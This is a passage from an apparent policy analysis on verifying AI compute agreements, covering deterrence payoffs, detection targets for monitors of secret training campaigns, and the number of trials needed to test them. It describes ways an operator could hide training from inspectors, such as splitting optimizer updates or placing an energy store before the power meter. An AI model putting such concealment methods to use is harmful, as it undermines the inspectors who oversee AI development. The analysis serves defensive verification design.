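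They do much more to deter an operator whose gain is only 0.47. Three of the four disguises would reduce its payoff by more than that, so training with them is unprofitable even if the inspector never finds it. The fourth, splitting the optimizer update, would leave a gain of less than 0.08, and a detection probability of about 6% would deter it. In this case the monitor contributes mainly by making undisguised training too likely to be detected, so the operator would need a disguise that removes most or all of the gain.

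How much disguise lowers the required detection probability depends on the size of the computing bill relative to the gain. If the campaign's computing bill were only a hundredth of the penalty, even the 267% disguise would lower the required probability by about half a percentage point. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may give such a cost little weight.

It may care more about the delay. If the operator cannot use more chips, a disguise that needs 81% more computing lengthens the response window from 4 months to almost 9, so the inspector has time for eight or nine monthly updates instead of four.

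An operator may be able to hide training without slowing it. Kimpson and colleagues describe an energy store between the chips and the power meter that would discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they exchange results, so the meter would record a steady load. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, its maintenance and some wasted energy. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid, so its presence would not prove concealment. The inspector could respond by placing a meter between the store and the chips. The concealment costs in the table should therefore count towards deterrence only after the inspector has blocked cheaper alternatives.

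### Stating the target

The next table shows how the target changes with the gain when b = 1, f = 0.5 and α = 1%. The third column shows how likely each of four monthly updates would have to be to expose the disguise, if the updates are independent and nothing else catches the operator.

| Gain d | Worst-case detection within 120 days | Needed from each of four updates | Requirement if hiding costs 0.5 |
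|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 32% | 9% | none |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 44% | 85% |
| 19 | 95% | 53% | 93% |

These figures assume that governments respond to every true alarm. If they respond to only 90% of them, the requirement for d = 4 rises from 80% to 89%.

For a gain of up to four times the penalty, the specification would read: *within 120 days of the start of a campaign on at least 10,000 chips, the monitoring system must raise an alarm with at least 80% probability, whichever disguise and training settings the operator chooses. Over the same period, the probability of any false alarm at a compliant site must be at most 1%, whatever permitted work the site does.* The specification should also state what the operator knows about the test, because an operator who has the current classifier is much harder to catch.

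The day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues comes closest to this form, because it gives a detection rate for whole runs at a fixed false-alarm probability, against an operator who knows the detector. The average detection rate of 87% meets the 80% target. If the operator could choose one of the rhythms for which the evidence did not build up, the detection rate would fall below even the 32% target.

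A government that wants assurance would set a higher target than deterrence requires. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives an example in which inspectors check satellites for nuclear warheads. If they examine 10% of the satellites and recognise a warhead 90% of the time, they have only 43% assurance that a state has deployed no more than five warheads. A state that has deployed five faces a 37% chance of discovery, which may be fully sufficient to deter it, according to the paper. Under the deterrence condition, that chance is sufficient if the gain is no more than about 60% of the penalty.

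Testing whether a monitoring system meets the specification would be demanding. To show with 95% confidence that the system has at least an 80% chance of detecting any one disguise, a testing team would have to run 14 independent trial campaigns, and the system would have to catch all 14. If it missed one, the team would need 22 campaigns in total. The team could not run each campaign for months, so it would have to use shorter trials and assume they represent longer ones. The result would also provide no evidence about disguises the team had not tried.

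The limit on false alarms is even harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that α is at most 1% would take 299 compliant windows of 120 days without a single false alarm, or about 98 years of monitoring at one site. Thirty sites could supply these windows in a little over three years, but only if they covered the full range of permitted work. Until then, the inspector would have to infer the rate from shorter recordings and assume something about how errors accumulate.
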